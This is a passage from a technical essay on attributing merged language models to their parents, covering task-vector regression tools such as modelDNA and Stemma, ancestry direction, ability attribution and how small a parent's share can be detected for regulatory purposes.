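| A | (0.02, 0, -0.02, 0) | 0.00056 | 0.7 |
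| B | (0, 0.02, 0, 0.02) | 0.00024 | 0.3 |
| C | (0.02, 0, 0.02, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The base's share is 1 − 0.7 − 0.3 − 0 = 0. Sibling C's share is also 0, even though its PCS with the merge was 0.9997. Its first change matches the merge's direction and its third goes against it by the same amount, so the two cancel. When task vectors aren't orthogonal, the computer has to solve for all the shares together, but the principle is the same.

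The condition number measures how unstable a regression is. It is the ratio of the largest to the smallest effect that equally large changes to the shares can have on the fitted weights. It is about 285 for the raw weights of the base, A, B and C, and 1, the lowest possible value, for the three task vectors.

Suppose, for example, that the merge's second weight is 0.001 too high and its fourth is 0.001 too low:

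| Method | Base | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, no constraint | -0.09 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Shares must add up to one | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |

This example makes the constrained version look better than it is, because the error happens to be orthogonal to all three task vectors. Other errors of the same size could shift a share by up to 0.05.

Bin Adil and Aamir report that the unconstrained version produces only noise on real models, which is a little surprising. If the task vectors are at right angles to the base model's weights, both versions should give the same shares apart from rounding error, and with half a million sampled weights, the vectors are probably close to that. The constrained version is still the safer choice.

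### Telling a merge from a sibling

The regression returns shares for any model, including one that isn't a merge. A close fit is not evidence either, since every mixture of relatives resembles every other relative. modelDNA therefore calculates how much better a mixture fits than the best single candidate does:

gain = 1 − (error left by the best mixture) / (error left by the best single candidate)

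In the worked example, A on its own leaves some error and the 0.7/0.3 mixture leaves none, so the gain is 1. Bin Adil and Aamir found that a merge with further fine-tuning scores around 0.4, while an ordinary fine-tune that is only a sibling of the candidates scores around 0.25. They set the threshold for calling a model a merge at 0.30. Below it, the tool still shows the shares but labels the result ambiguous or single-parent.

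They attribute the sibling's 0.25 to chance, but it looks more like geometry. Take C as the suspect, with A and B as the only candidates. The squared distance from C to either one is 0.0016, and from C to their midpoint it is 0.0012, so the gain is exactly 0.25. As in the similarity tests, averaging brings a merge closer to the rest of its family. (This assumes that modelDNA measures error as a squared distance, which would explain the reported figure.)

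If that is right, the threshold is less safe than it seems. With three uninvolved siblings whose changes are equally large and unrelated, the gain would be one third, enough for the tool to report a merge falsely, and it would approach one half as more such siblings were added. Including the base should prevent this, provided the tool counts it as a single candidate, because the base's squared distance from C is only 0.0008 and no mixture of A and B is closer.

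### Three models with known ancestry

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on three models whose makers had documented how they built them.

| Model | Published ancestry | Estimated shares | Gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B | SLERP of two parents, with shares that vary by layer | 0.644 and 0.356 overall | 0.78 | merge |
| Monarch-7B | DARE-TIES of three parents at 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 | 0.219 | ambiguous |
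| AlphaMonarch-7B | fine-tune of a fine-tune of Monarch-7B | 1.000 for Monarch | about 0 | single parent |

The most impressive result is for *NeuralPipe-7B*. According to mlabonne, the share of one parent, NeuralHermes, rises unevenly from 0 in the first layer's attention weights to 1 in the last layer's, while its share of the feed-forward weights falls from 1 to 0. Bin Adil and Aamir ran the regression separately for each layer and recovered both curves. Their estimates correlated with the published values at 0.999 for attention, with no error above 0.048, and at 0.970 for the feed-forward weights. The only visible error in the feed-forward curve was in the first layer, where the two parents are almost identical and any share would fit about equally well.

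The overall shares are 0.644 and 0.356, even though each published curve averages exactly 0.5, because a regression over the whole model gives more influence to layers where the parents differ more. With two parents, the overall share is an average of the layer shares, each weighted by the squared distance between the parents in that layer. Suppose one parent has a share of 0.2 in one layer and 0.8 in another, and the parents are three times as far apart in the second. The plain average is 0.5, but the regression gives (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 9) / 10 = 0.74.

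A single overall share can't follow the curves, which is probably why the gain was 0.78 instead of close to 1. It would describe newer recipes even less well. *Darwin Family* (2026) introduces a method that searches for a separate ratio for every block of weights. With two parents, each block follows the formula

θ(merge) = θ(base) + (1 − r)τ(A) + rτ(B)

where r can differ from block to block. Regression suits this formula well, but the answer would be a long list of ratios.

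For Monarch-7B, all three estimates were within 0.011 of the recipe, and the base's share was estimated at -0.01, close to its true value of zero. However, modelDNA didn't classify Monarch as a merge because the gain was below 0.30. Bin Adil and Aamir attribute this to two of the parents having very similar task vectors and to DARE adding a lot of random noise.

If DARE keeps each change with probability q, its formula implies that this noise is typically √((1 − q)/q) times the size of the original change. Monarch's recipe keeps about 60% of the changes, so the noise is about 0.82 times the size of each task vector. It has little effect on the estimated shares because it largely averages out over half a million weights. But no mixture of the parents can reproduce the noise, so it remains as error and lowers the gain.

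However, noise explains only part of Monarch's low score. A rough calculation that ignores the sign vote gives a gain of about 0.75 for three equal parents with unrelated task vectors and the same amount of noise. Most of the shortfall probably comes from the parents' similarity, which lets one parent substitute for another. Noise would be the main problem for recipes that keep only 10% of the changes. With such a recipe, two equal, unrelated parents would have a gain of about 0.1, far below the threshold, even if the estimated shares were accurate.

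Monarch may also have been an easy test of TIES. When parents have nearly the same task vectors, their changes to a weight rarely have opposite signs, so the sign vote would have had few conflicts to resolve.

In the AlphaMonarch test, the candidates were Monarch-7B and two decoys, and the regression assigned the whole share to Monarch. Bin Adil and Aamir call Monarch the model's immediate ancestor, but mlabonne's model card lists NeuralMonarch-7B between them, so the model that modelDNA identified as the only parent is actually a grandparent. A tester could not have known this from the result, because the two rounds of preference training had barely changed the weights.

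### Similar parents and missing candidates

Similar parents cause trouble because their contributions are interchangeable. If two candidates had identical task vectors and a combined share of 0.7, the regression could split the 0.7 between them in any way without changing the fit. The total would still be reliable. For two task vectors with a correlation of r, the error in each one's share grows by a factor of

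1 / √(1 − r²)

compared with unrelated task vectors. modelDNA issues a warning when r is above 0.95, where the factor is 3.2. The two similar parents of Monarch, which probably descend from the same earlier merge, had a correlation of 0.987, for a factor of 6.2.

Parents made independently tend to be much easier to separate. In *Souper-Model*, Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025) measured an average cosine similarity of only 0.042 between the task vectors of the fine-tunes they merged. The hardest cases are therefore probably the merges of merges that hobbyists produced during the boom.

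A missing parent is a more serious problem. When Bin Adil and Aamir left AlphaMonarch's true ancestor off the list and included the previous generation instead, the regression spread the weight over those older models and gave one of them a share of 0.44. The gain was too low for a merge verdict, which signaled doubt about the result, but the 0.44 share still reflected inheritance from further back rather than a step in any recipe.

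A missing parent can also mislead in the opposite direction, as the four-weight example shows. If the candidates are the base, A and C, with B left out, the regression still gives A a share of 0.7. It assigns B's 0.3 to the base because B's changes are at right angles to A's and C's, so the merged model looks like a diluted copy of A. If B's changes had partly resembled C's, some of B's share would have gone to C.

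modelDNA can't draw up the list itself. Its general scan compares a suspect with 37 base models and is good at finding the family. On a test set of real models, it attributed all 13 scored suspects to the right base and made no false match among 107 wrong pairings. But Bin Adil and Aamir left wrong parents from the same family out of those pairings, because they really are related to the suspect. The scan suggests a merge only if the suspect matches two different families, and most merges stay within one. It gave AlphaMonarch the verdict of an unresolved family match, which is correct but wouldn't lead anyone to the Beagle models.

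One possible improvement is to let a detector answer "none of these". *Neural Lineage* (2024) describes a trained detector for image models that scores each candidate parent and also scores the possibility that the parent is absent. The researchers removed one model from a list of seven but kept its fine-tunes in the test. The detector correctly answered "none of these" for almost all of those fine-tunes, although the extra option sometimes made it less accurate on the other models. Merges are harder because some parents may be on the list while others are missing, so a single answer for the whole model wouldn't be enough.

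modelDNA also refuses to analyse a merge whose depth has changed. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which has 48 layers where its source had 32, and reported the difference in layer counts as the reason. A splice that kept the original number of layers should be much easier, with a share of 1 for the right parent in each layer and 0 for the rest.

Reordering a merge's hidden units would defeat the regression, as it defeats other tests that compare weights position by position. Bin Adil and Aamir use a separate score, based on singular values, that would still show the family but can't recover the shares.

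### Stemma's four merges

A second tool, the research prototype *Stemma*, takes a similar approach but allows no negative shares and favours solutions with few parents. Its developer tested it on 20 models built for the purpose, four of them merges, and included decoys among the candidates.

| Merging method | Merges | Parents found | Mean error in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARE | 1 | 100% | 0.0004 |
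| SLERP | 1 | 100% | 0.027 |
| TIES | 2 | 58% | 0.126 |
| All | 4 | 79% | 0.070 |

Stemma returned no false parents, even though the candidates included decoys as well as true parents. The similarity tests on EvoLLM-JP lacked this control. The developer chose to risk missing some true parents in order to reduce false matches, reasoning that a false match implicates a model that was not part of the merge.

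Both of the incomplete results were for TIES merges. The only simple pattern that fits the published scores is that Stemma found one of two parents in the first merge and two of three in the second. This could be because a parent that loses many of the TIES votes on the direction of each weight's change leaves only a weak trace, which a method that prefers few parents may round down to zero. Lost votes can be very common. In the merges that Maiti and colleagues analysed, two models had changed in the opposite direction from the third for 53% of the weights that had changed. Among the largest 10% of changes, the figure was 82%.

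The two evaluations are tiny. Bin Adil and Aamir checked two merges and one descendant of a merge, all from the Mistral family and made by the same person. Stemma's developer checked four models. Neither evaluation tested a merge against dozens of real siblings, and no one has yet compared the tools on the same models. The very low error for DARE in Stemma's table comes from a single merge, as does the good result for NeuralPipe's layer curves. These results show that recovering shares is possible, but they aren't enough to estimate an error rate.

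Both tools also assume that the model is a linear combination of its parents. Stemma can't represent a recipe that subtracts a task vector, such as the one that made GPT-2 less toxic. modelDNA can return a negative share, with a note to check first whether similar candidates produced it by accident.

### Which model came first

To infer ancestry from the shares, a tester has to know which model is the merge. If the merge equals 0.7 × A + 0.3 × B, then A equals 1.43 × merge − 0.43 × B, so a regression that allowed negative shares would fit A perfectly as a product of the merge and B. Requiring positive shares rules out that reading, but it assumes that no one made a model by subtracting another model's weights.

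Distance from the base can't settle the question. In the four-weight example, an equal merge of A and B lies closer to the base than either parent does. Stemma's developer found the same pattern in trained models, after merging two descendants of one model at shares of 0.6 and 0.4:

| Model | Distance from the common ancestor |
|---|---|
| First parent | 0.000820 |
| Second parent | 0.001610 |
| Merge | 0.000678 |

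The merged model is newer than both its parents but lies closer to their common ancestor than either does, so a method that ordered models by distance from that ancestor would place it before them.

Other signs of age are available only in some cases. Stemma correctly identified the older model in all seven pairs where the change had destroyed information or added something recognisable (quantisation, pruning or an enlarged vocabulary). Rounding removes digits that can't be restored, for example, so the rounded copy must be the later one. The tool gave no answer for the other three pairs, which involved fine-tuning or further pretraining. The size of the weights didn't show which model was older, because it fell in all eight matrices examined when Qwen2.5-0.5B became an instruction-following model but rose in all eight for SmolLM2-135M.

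Outputs can sometimes show direction where weights can't. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, use the fact that fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples. A child inherits its parent's increases and adds one of its own. For each fine-tuning task, they calculate

δ(f → m) = average of (log-likelihood under m − log-likelihood under f)

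over a set of examples. If f is m's parent, δ should be clearly positive for one task and near zero for all the others. Swapping the two models reverses its sign, so the measure has a direction, which a similarity score does not.

Their method, TRACE (unrelated to the Trace score of Chen and colleagues), then finds the tree with the highest total score. On 25 small trees of seven or nine models, it picked the right parent 74% of the time when it had the actual training examples, compared with 17% or less for guessing. The tester has to know all the tasks, and every intermediate model must be present.

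Ogawa and colleagues exclude merges because a merge doesn't fit in a tree. If A had learned mathematics and B programming, their merge would probably show increases on both. TRACE would then report a plausible but false history, either that the merge was A with later training in programming or that it was B with later training in mathematics.

For merges on a public site, the most practical evidence of which models came first is still the upload date, supported by a regression showing that the later model is a mixture of the earlier ones with positive coefficients.

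### Shares of weights and shares of abilities

Even an exact share of the weights doesn't show what a parent contributed to the merge's abilities. Maiti and colleagues merged the same three 8-billion-weight models in several ways. Each parent scored 33% to 34% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The TIES and DARE merges scored about 8%, while a weighted average at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scored 38.9%. On TruthfulQA, all the merges scored about the same as the parents.

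A parent's influence on different abilities can also change at different rates. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) describes merging models trained on Basque, Galician, Catalan or Spanish with instruction-following models. Raising the language-specific model's share tended to make the merged model worse at following instructions. No merging method was best for every language, so there is no general rule for converting a share into an expected score.

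The most direct way to value a parent is to see what happens without it. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced for cooperative games in 1953, does this for every possible combination. If v is the score of the merge made from a given set of models, then

φᵢ = average over all orderings of [v(models before i, plus i) − v(models before i)]

Suppose A alone scores 60, B alone scores 40 and their merge scores 70. If A comes first, it adds 60 and B adds 10. If B comes first, it adds 40 and A adds 30. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 45 for A and 25 for B, which add up to the merge's score.

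An early application was in speech recognition. *Acoustic Model Optimization over Multiple Data Sources* (2024) points out that a model can perform well by itself and still add little to a merge. It uses the proportion of words that a merge recognises correctly as v, and samples random combinations to save time.

Maiti and colleagues used questions in several languages to calculate Shapley values for four mathematics models based on a 7-billion-weight Llama. The values varied widely between the models. A merge that gave a weak model a share of 0.9 and two others 0.05 each averaged 37.0, compared with 51.7 for their best recipe.

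Four models require 15 test merges, and ten would require 1,023. The calculation also needs every parent, so it can only be done after attribution has identified them all. It measures each model's contribution under a specified merging method and on one benchmark, so the same parent could have a high value for mathematics and a negative one for translation.

A merge can also have abilities that belong to no single parent. Maiti and colleagues found that a 70-billion-weight merge with parent shares of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 solved about 97% of the tool-use tasks that each parent could solve. It also solved 32 of the 380 tasks that all three parents had failed. The 97% figures are weak evidence of what each parent contributed, because the parents could solve many of the same tasks. The parent with a share of 0.2 may have supplied a fifth of those abilities or almost none.

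A simpler measure is the proportion of a parent's test questions that the parent answers correctly and the merge gets wrong. *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting* (2026) uses it to give parents with a high proportion more weight in a second merge. A low proportion doesn't prove that the parent contributed much, since another parent might have supplied the same answers.

Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025), in *MERGE³*, come closest to estimating a share of abilities. They borrow item response theory from educational testing, which explains a person's answers by a few hidden abilities and the difficulty of each question. The probability of a correct answer is

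P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a·γ + b))

where γ lists the model's abilities, a shows which abilities the question needs, and b is its difficulty. They then assume that a merge's abilities are a mixture of its parents':

γ(merge) = w₁γ₁ + w₂γ₂

One method treats a merged model's abilities as a weighted sum of its two parents' abilities, with coefficients w₁ and w₂ that need not add up to one. It estimates the parents' abilities from a full benchmark, then fits the coefficients to the merge's answers on a small part of that benchmark, without using the merge's weights. Suppose one parent has abilities of 2 in mathematics and 0 in Japanese, and the other has 0 and 1. If the merge performed like a model with abilities of 1.8 and 0.9, w₁ and w₂ would both be 0.9, even if each parent had supplied half the merge's weights.

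These estimates were closer to the merges' full-benchmark abilities than those from standard methods that ignore the parents. But Mencattini and colleagues designed them to predict scores with little computation during a search for better recipes, rather than to measure each parent's contribution. They admit that interference between parents can break the assumption, and defend it only for merges that improve on their parents. Crisostomi repeats that defence in his thesis, but it would not apply to the TIES merges that lost most of their reasoning ability. Similar parents are a problem for this method too, because if two parents have the same abilities, no set of answers can show which of them the merge got those abilities from.

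## How small a share can still be detected

Someone might merge a controlled model with others, hoping to make its trace too faint to find. Whether that would work depends on the power of the test, which is the probability that it detects a relationship that exists. Power depends on the controlled model's share of the merge, the noise in the weights and how many false alarms the tester will accept.

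Few published tests of merges vary how much each parent contributes. For example, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) introduces a fingerprint called TrFP and reports scores well above 0.5 between EvoLLM-JP-7B and each of its parents. But EvoLLM-JP is a ready-made merge with fixed shares, so its scores can't be used to find the smallest share the test can detect.

How much merging dilutes a controlled model depends on whether that model is the base the other parents come from, one of several fine-tunes of the same base, or a model trained separately.

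### The controlled model as the common base

Merging fine-tunes of a base model barely dilutes the base, because their average is usually closer to the base than the individual fine-tunes are. If n parents have task vectors of length d at right angles to each other, the equal-weight average of the parents is d/√n from the base. A merge of sixteen such parents is therefore a quarter as far from the base as each parent is.

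Real fine-tunes are already close together. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between two models by dividing the length of the difference between their weights by the length of one model's weights. The distance was 0.55% and 0.64% for two pairs of 7-billion-weight models that others had merged successfully, and 7.9% for the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-4B. Even at 7.9%, two models with weights of equal length have a cosine similarity of about 0.997, so a family test should easily recognise an average of them.

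A tester can usually also show that the merge came after the base. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares two models using a third from the same family, the witness. From each of the two models, it measures the cosine between the direction to the other model and the direction to the witness. The directions from the base to two descendants are usually unrelated. The directions from a descendant to the base and to the witness are partly the same, because reaching either means undoing the descendant's own changes. For the equal merge of A and B in the four-weight example, with the uninvolved sibling C as witness, the cosine is 0 from the base and 0.58 from the merge. The lower value correctly identifies the base as the ancestor.

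Li and colleagues merged pairs of siblings in equal and 25/75 proportions, using TIES and SLERP. The method placed the merge below the base about 96% to 97% of the time with one witness, and at least 97.5% of the time with every available witness. It was less accurate at picking the base out of four models, with accuracy as low as 81% for uneven SLERP merges. The method doesn't identify the merge's parents, but an owner whose controlled model is the base doesn't need to know them.

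### One fine-tune among siblings

If the controlled model is one of several sibling fine-tunes, merging dilutes its task vector. A regression on the candidates' task vectors can estimate its share. The standard error of that estimate, which is the typical size of its chance error, determines how small a share can be distinguished from zero.

Let x be the controlled model's task vector at N sampled weights. Let y be the merge's changes from the base at the same positions, after subtracting the other parents' contributions. If α is the true share and e is noise, then y = αx + e, and the least-squares estimate is

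estimate = Σxy / Σx² = α + Σxe / Σx²

Suppose the noise is independent from one weight to the next and has typical size σ, and the entries of the task vector have typical size s. Then

standard error = σ / (s√N)

modelDNA's regression uses about 500,000 sampled weights, and Bin Adil and Aamir describe the noise that DARE added to Monarch-7B as comparable in size to the task vectors. Setting σ equal to s gives a standard error of 1/√500,000, or about 0.0014. A share of 1% is then seven standard errors above zero, which chance would produce less than once in a trillion tests.

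Small shares are much harder to detect if another candidate has a similar task vector. The correlation between two of Monarch's parents is 0.987. At that correlation, the standard error is 6.2 times as large, or about 0.009. A share of 1% is then only about one standard error above zero, so it can't be reliably distinguished from zero.

The next table shows the smallest share that such a test would detect 95% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, for example, the estimate must exceed 3.09 standard errors. The true share must be another 1.64 standard errors higher for the estimate to pass that threshold 95% of the time.

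| False alarms per candidate | No similar candidate | A candidate correlated at 0.987 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 5.6% |

These figures are illustrative, not measured detection limits. They assume that the merge is a linear combination of its parents, that the candidate list includes the base and every parent, and that the noise is independent and unrelated to the task vectors. The real errors for Monarch were between 0.007 and 0.011, five to eight times the standard error of 0.0014. The similarity between its parents probably explains part of the gap, and the TIES vote may explain some of the rest. For the two TIES merges in *Stemma*, the average error was 0.126. Sampling more weights would not remove errors caused by using the wrong formula.

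Rounding can also erase a small share. Suppose the controlled model and another parent differ by 0.002 at some weight, and the controlled model's share is 1%. The merged weight then differs from the other parent's by 0.00002. Around a weight of 0.02, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 has steps of about 0.00012, so the merged weight would round back to the other parent's value. Smaller weights have finer steps, so part of the trace might survive. At weights where rounding erases the trace, the controlled model has also contributed nothing to the merge.

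Whether a small share is detected also depends on the statistic. modelDNA's merge verdict, with its threshold of 0.30, would miss a 1% share here because including the controlled model removes only about 0.02% of the squared error.

### Similar, missing and larger siblings

High correlations between siblings seem to be rare. Li and colleagues compared task vectors from 176 models in 16 families and found a median correlation of about 0.0006, which is too low to affect the standard error in practice. However, some pairs had much higher correlations. The last column shows 0.0014 multiplied by 1/√(1 − r²) for each pair, where r is the correlation.

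| Pair | Base model | Correlation | Standard error of a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT and MamayLM | Gemma-3-4B-it | 0.584 | 0.002 |
| malayalam-gpt2 and TinyStoriesTest | GPT-2 | 0.965 | 0.005 |
| OpenThinker-Agent-v1 and its SFT version | Qwen3-8B | 0.9985 | 0.026 |
| Two DPO fine-tunes | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.9999 | 0.10 |

Li and colleagues took the family relationships from Hugging Face, so some of these "siblings" may be parent and child. For example, the names of the two OpenThinker models suggest that one is a further-trained version of the other.

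A missing sibling is more dangerous than a similar one on the list, because it can produce a false accusation. If an unlisted parent has a share of β, it shifts the controlled model's estimated share by

shift = β × r × (length of the unlisted task vector / length of the controlled model's)

MamayLM's task vector is 0.89 times as long as BgGPT's. If a tester examined a copy of MamayLM and MamayLM was not on the list, the regression would give BgGPT a share of about 0.52, although BgGPT contributed nothing.

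Weak correlations can also produce false shares. In the SmolLM2-135M family, the median correlation was 0.011, so an unlisted parent with a share close to one would typically give an uninvolved sibling of the same size a share of about 1.1%. That is eight standard errors above zero and would look like overwhelming evidence that the sibling was a parent. Sampling more weights would make the false share look even more significant, because the standard error would shrink and the share would not.

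Task vectors also vary greatly in length. In 10% of comparisons, the second sibling's task vector was at least 45 times as long as the first's. If the controlled model had the shorter vector and the noise were as large as the longer one, the standard error would be 0.064. The model's share would then have to be about 30% for a test with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 to detect it. A lightly trained model is therefore much harder to detect in a merge, though someone who copies it also gains less over the base model.

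### Repeated merging and lost ability

If someone merges a model equally with a sibling, then merges the result equally with another, the first model's share halves each time. After k merges it is 1/2ᵏ. With the standard errors from the illustration, it would stand out as follows:

| Equal merges | Share | Standard errors above zero, no similar candidate | With a candidate correlated at 0.987 |
|---|---|---|---|
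| 1 | 50% | 354 | 57 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 88 | 14 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 22 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 5.5 | 0.9 |

This assumes that the noise doesn't build up and that the tester has every other parent, which becomes less likely with each merge. The share also halves only if the new partner contains none of the controlled model. If the controlled model's share is 50% in both partners, it is also 50% in their merge. Hobbyists often merged models that shared ancestors, so a popular ancestor's share could stay high for many generations.

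Whether an ownership mark survives merging depends on the kind of mark as well as the marked model's share of the merge. Cong and colleagues found that merging could undermine a watermark, while a fingerprint could survive.

Dilution usually costs ability as well. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned the same base on eight language tasks and merged all eight models. In a plain average each has a share of one eighth, the same as a model has after three halvings. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

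| Task | Accuracy of the fine-tune | Accuracy of the average | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 96.0% | 94.5% | 1.6% |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 86.1% | 82.5% | 4.2% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 88.0% | 74.0% | 15.9% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 88.0% | 63.2% | 28.2% |
| Pronouns (WNLI) | 78.9% | 19.7% | 75.0% |

The average loss over all eight tasks was 17%. On duplicate questions, all five merging methods scored exactly 63.2%, which suggests that every merge gave nearly all the questions the same answer. The small losses are harder to interpret because they are measured against the fine-tune rather than the base. The base or the other seven parents may have supplied most of the ability at sentiment analysis.

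Cao and colleagues found that large losses of ability after merging were associated with differences in how the fine-tunes represented text internally. Measures of conflict between task vectors, including cosine similarity, predicted the losses poorly. The correlation that determines how precisely a tester can measure a parent's share is therefore of little use for predicting whether that parent's ability survived.

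Other work is more favourable to merging. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), task-arithmetic merges improved more over the base model, on average, as the number of fine-tunes rose. A merge can improve on average while losing one parent's speciality, so this is consistent with Cao and colleagues' findings. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's description of its own model, reports that a merge of several specialised models came close to matching each one's ability. It also reports that merging a specialised model back with its base can restore abilities damaged by the specialised training while keeping the newly trained ability.

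As a parent's share of a merge falls, some of its abilities disappear long before its trace does. Lan and colleagues averaged the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3 at many shares. Reasoning scores rose slowly until the Thinking model's share reached 0.6 to 0.7, then jumped. They tested this range in steps of 0.01, with 20 repeats per test. For the 30-billion-weight model, most of the gain on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition came between 0.60 and 0.63, but the gain on the harder HMMT 2025 problems began only around 0.69. An equal merge would therefore lose most of the Thinking model's advantage while leaving a trace hundreds of standard errors above zero. The DeepSeek merges of Klagges and colleagues improved more gradually, so there is no general share at which a parent stops being useful.

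### A separately trained model

Song and Zheng note that averaging a controlled model with a separately trained one usually ruins both, unless the mismatch between their units is resolved first. If the controlled model's share is very small, the merge may still work, but only because the merged model is almost entirely the other model.

For two unrelated models of the same overall size, the cosine similarity between the merge and a parent with share w is

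cosine = w / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

This gives a cosine of 0.32 for a share of 0.25 and 0.11 for a share of 0.1. The second figure would be hard to distinguish from background similarity. Thakur and Khoury measured a cosine of 0.089 between Llama-2-7B and OpenLLaMA and 0.158 between Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, although the models in each pair have separate origins.

### Centered residual signatures

In August 2026, Thakur and Khoury introduced centered residual signatures, which greatly reduce this background similarity. The method needs only the weights. It works on residual networks, a class that includes most language models, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it:

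1. In each block, multiply the output matrix by the input matrix to get a square matrix M with d rows.
2. Average the entries on M's diagonal and subtract that average from each of them. This is the centering step, R = M − (trace(M)/d) × I, where the trace is the sum of the diagonal and I is the identity matrix.
3. Scale R to length one. This is the block's signature.
4. Match the blocks of the two models so that their signatures agree as closely as possible, and average the cosine similarities.
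5. Call the models related if the score is higher than that of any independently trained model in a reference set.

For example, if M has the rows (-3, 1) and (0.5, -1), its diagonal averages -2. Subtracting that average from each diagonal entry leaves the rows (-1, 1) and (0.5, 1). Training tends to give M a strong diagonal whatever the model's ancestry, so removing this shared part makes unrelated models look less alike. In small GPT-2-style models, this centering cut the average similarity between unrelated pairs from 0.027 to 0.0015. Reordering the hidden units has no effect because it doesn't change M.

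With Llama-2-7B, the chat model scored 0.995 and Vicuna-7B 0.996, but Code Llama scored only 0.336. Heavy further training can therefore weaken a base model's trace far more than merging its fine-tunes would. (The text puts all seven unrelated models below 0.00005, but the table gives OpenLLaMA-7B a score of 0.0004.)

Thakur and Khoury also built 40 test pairs by combining a reference network with an independently trained donor. Half were grafts, in which they copied 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16 of the reference's 16 blocks into the donor. The other half were weighted averages that gave the reference a share of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The AUROC in the next table is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair outscores an unrelated one. The rank correlation measures how closely the scores follow the reference's true share.

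| Method | AUROC, grafts | AUROC, merges | Rank correlation, grafts | Rank correlation, merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered residual signatures | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Plain cosine of the weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| CKA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The scores clearly rise with the share, but they are weak evidence about small shares in real language models. The networks were tiny, with 16 blocks and layers 48 units wide, and were trained on artificial regression problems. A pair counted as related only if the reference supplied at least half the blocks or had a share of at least 0.5. A merge with a share of 0.25 counted as unrelated, so a perfect AUROC required ranking it below the half-and-half merges. The experiments included no shares between 0 and 0.25. Plain cosine similarity did at least as well, so the new method's advantage is its resistance to reordering.

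A rough calculation suggests how the method might behave at smaller shares. Both matrices in M contain the reference's weights at share w, so their product contains the reference's own M at w². If all the other terms are unrelated and of similar size, the score is about

score = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

The formula gives a score of 0.5 for a share of 0.5, 0.1 for 0.25 and 0.012 for 0.1. In a similar set of tiny networks, unrelated pairs scored as high as 0.20, so a share of 0.25 could easily go unnoticed. Against Llama-2's background of 0.0004, the smallest detectable share would be about 2%, though only an experiment on large models could confirm this. That limit would apply only to separately trained parents, because siblings in one family inherit most of the same signature.

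### What a rule would have to fix

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake a lineage tool can make, and so does *Stemma*'s developer. That makes sense for a public tool whose results could damage someone's reputation. But for a regulator looking for copies of a dangerous model, a missed copy could do more harm than an unnecessary investigation. The regulator could use a low threshold for opening an inquiry and a much higher one for imposing a penalty.

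The balance also depends on how many models someone scans. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 models contain the controlled model at a share that the test detects 95% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the scan would flag nine or ten of those models, along with about 100 that don't contain it. With a rate of one in 10,000, it would falsely flag only about one. In the illustration with no similar candidate, this stricter standard raises the smallest detectable share only from about 0.6% to 0.8%. Chance errors can therefore be reduced with little loss of sensitivity, unlike errors from missing siblings.

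A rule against merging a controlled model would have to set a minimum share and define how that share is measured. In an average of fine-tunes whose shares add up to one, the base model has a coefficient of zero, even though the merge inherits nearly all its weights from the base. A rule based only on coefficients would therefore exempt the base model. TIES merges and splices would need other measures because they have no single share for each parent. The minimum should be well above the smallest share that available tests can detect, or enforcement would depend on chance.

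The rule would also need a reference set of models. To accuse someone of using a particular fine-tune, a tester needs its siblings, especially the similar ones, and someone has to keep copies of models that publishers delete. To show only that a merge belongs to a family, the tester needs independently trained models. Thakur and Khoury point out that the number of separate origins matters for this test, not the number of pairs. Their 84 unrelated pairs of tiny networks involved only three reference models, so they provide much less evidence about false alarms than 84 independent comparisons would.

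Finally, the rule would need an error rate, defined either for each comparison or for a whole scan. A tester who checks 1,000 uninvolved siblings with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 should expect one false accusation. modelDNA made no false matches in 107 pairings, which is consistent with a true false-match rate of up to about 2.8%, even if we treat the pairings as independent. None of the pairings tested whether it would match a model to the wrong parent in the right family, which is the mistake that matters most when the controlled model is one fine-tune among many.
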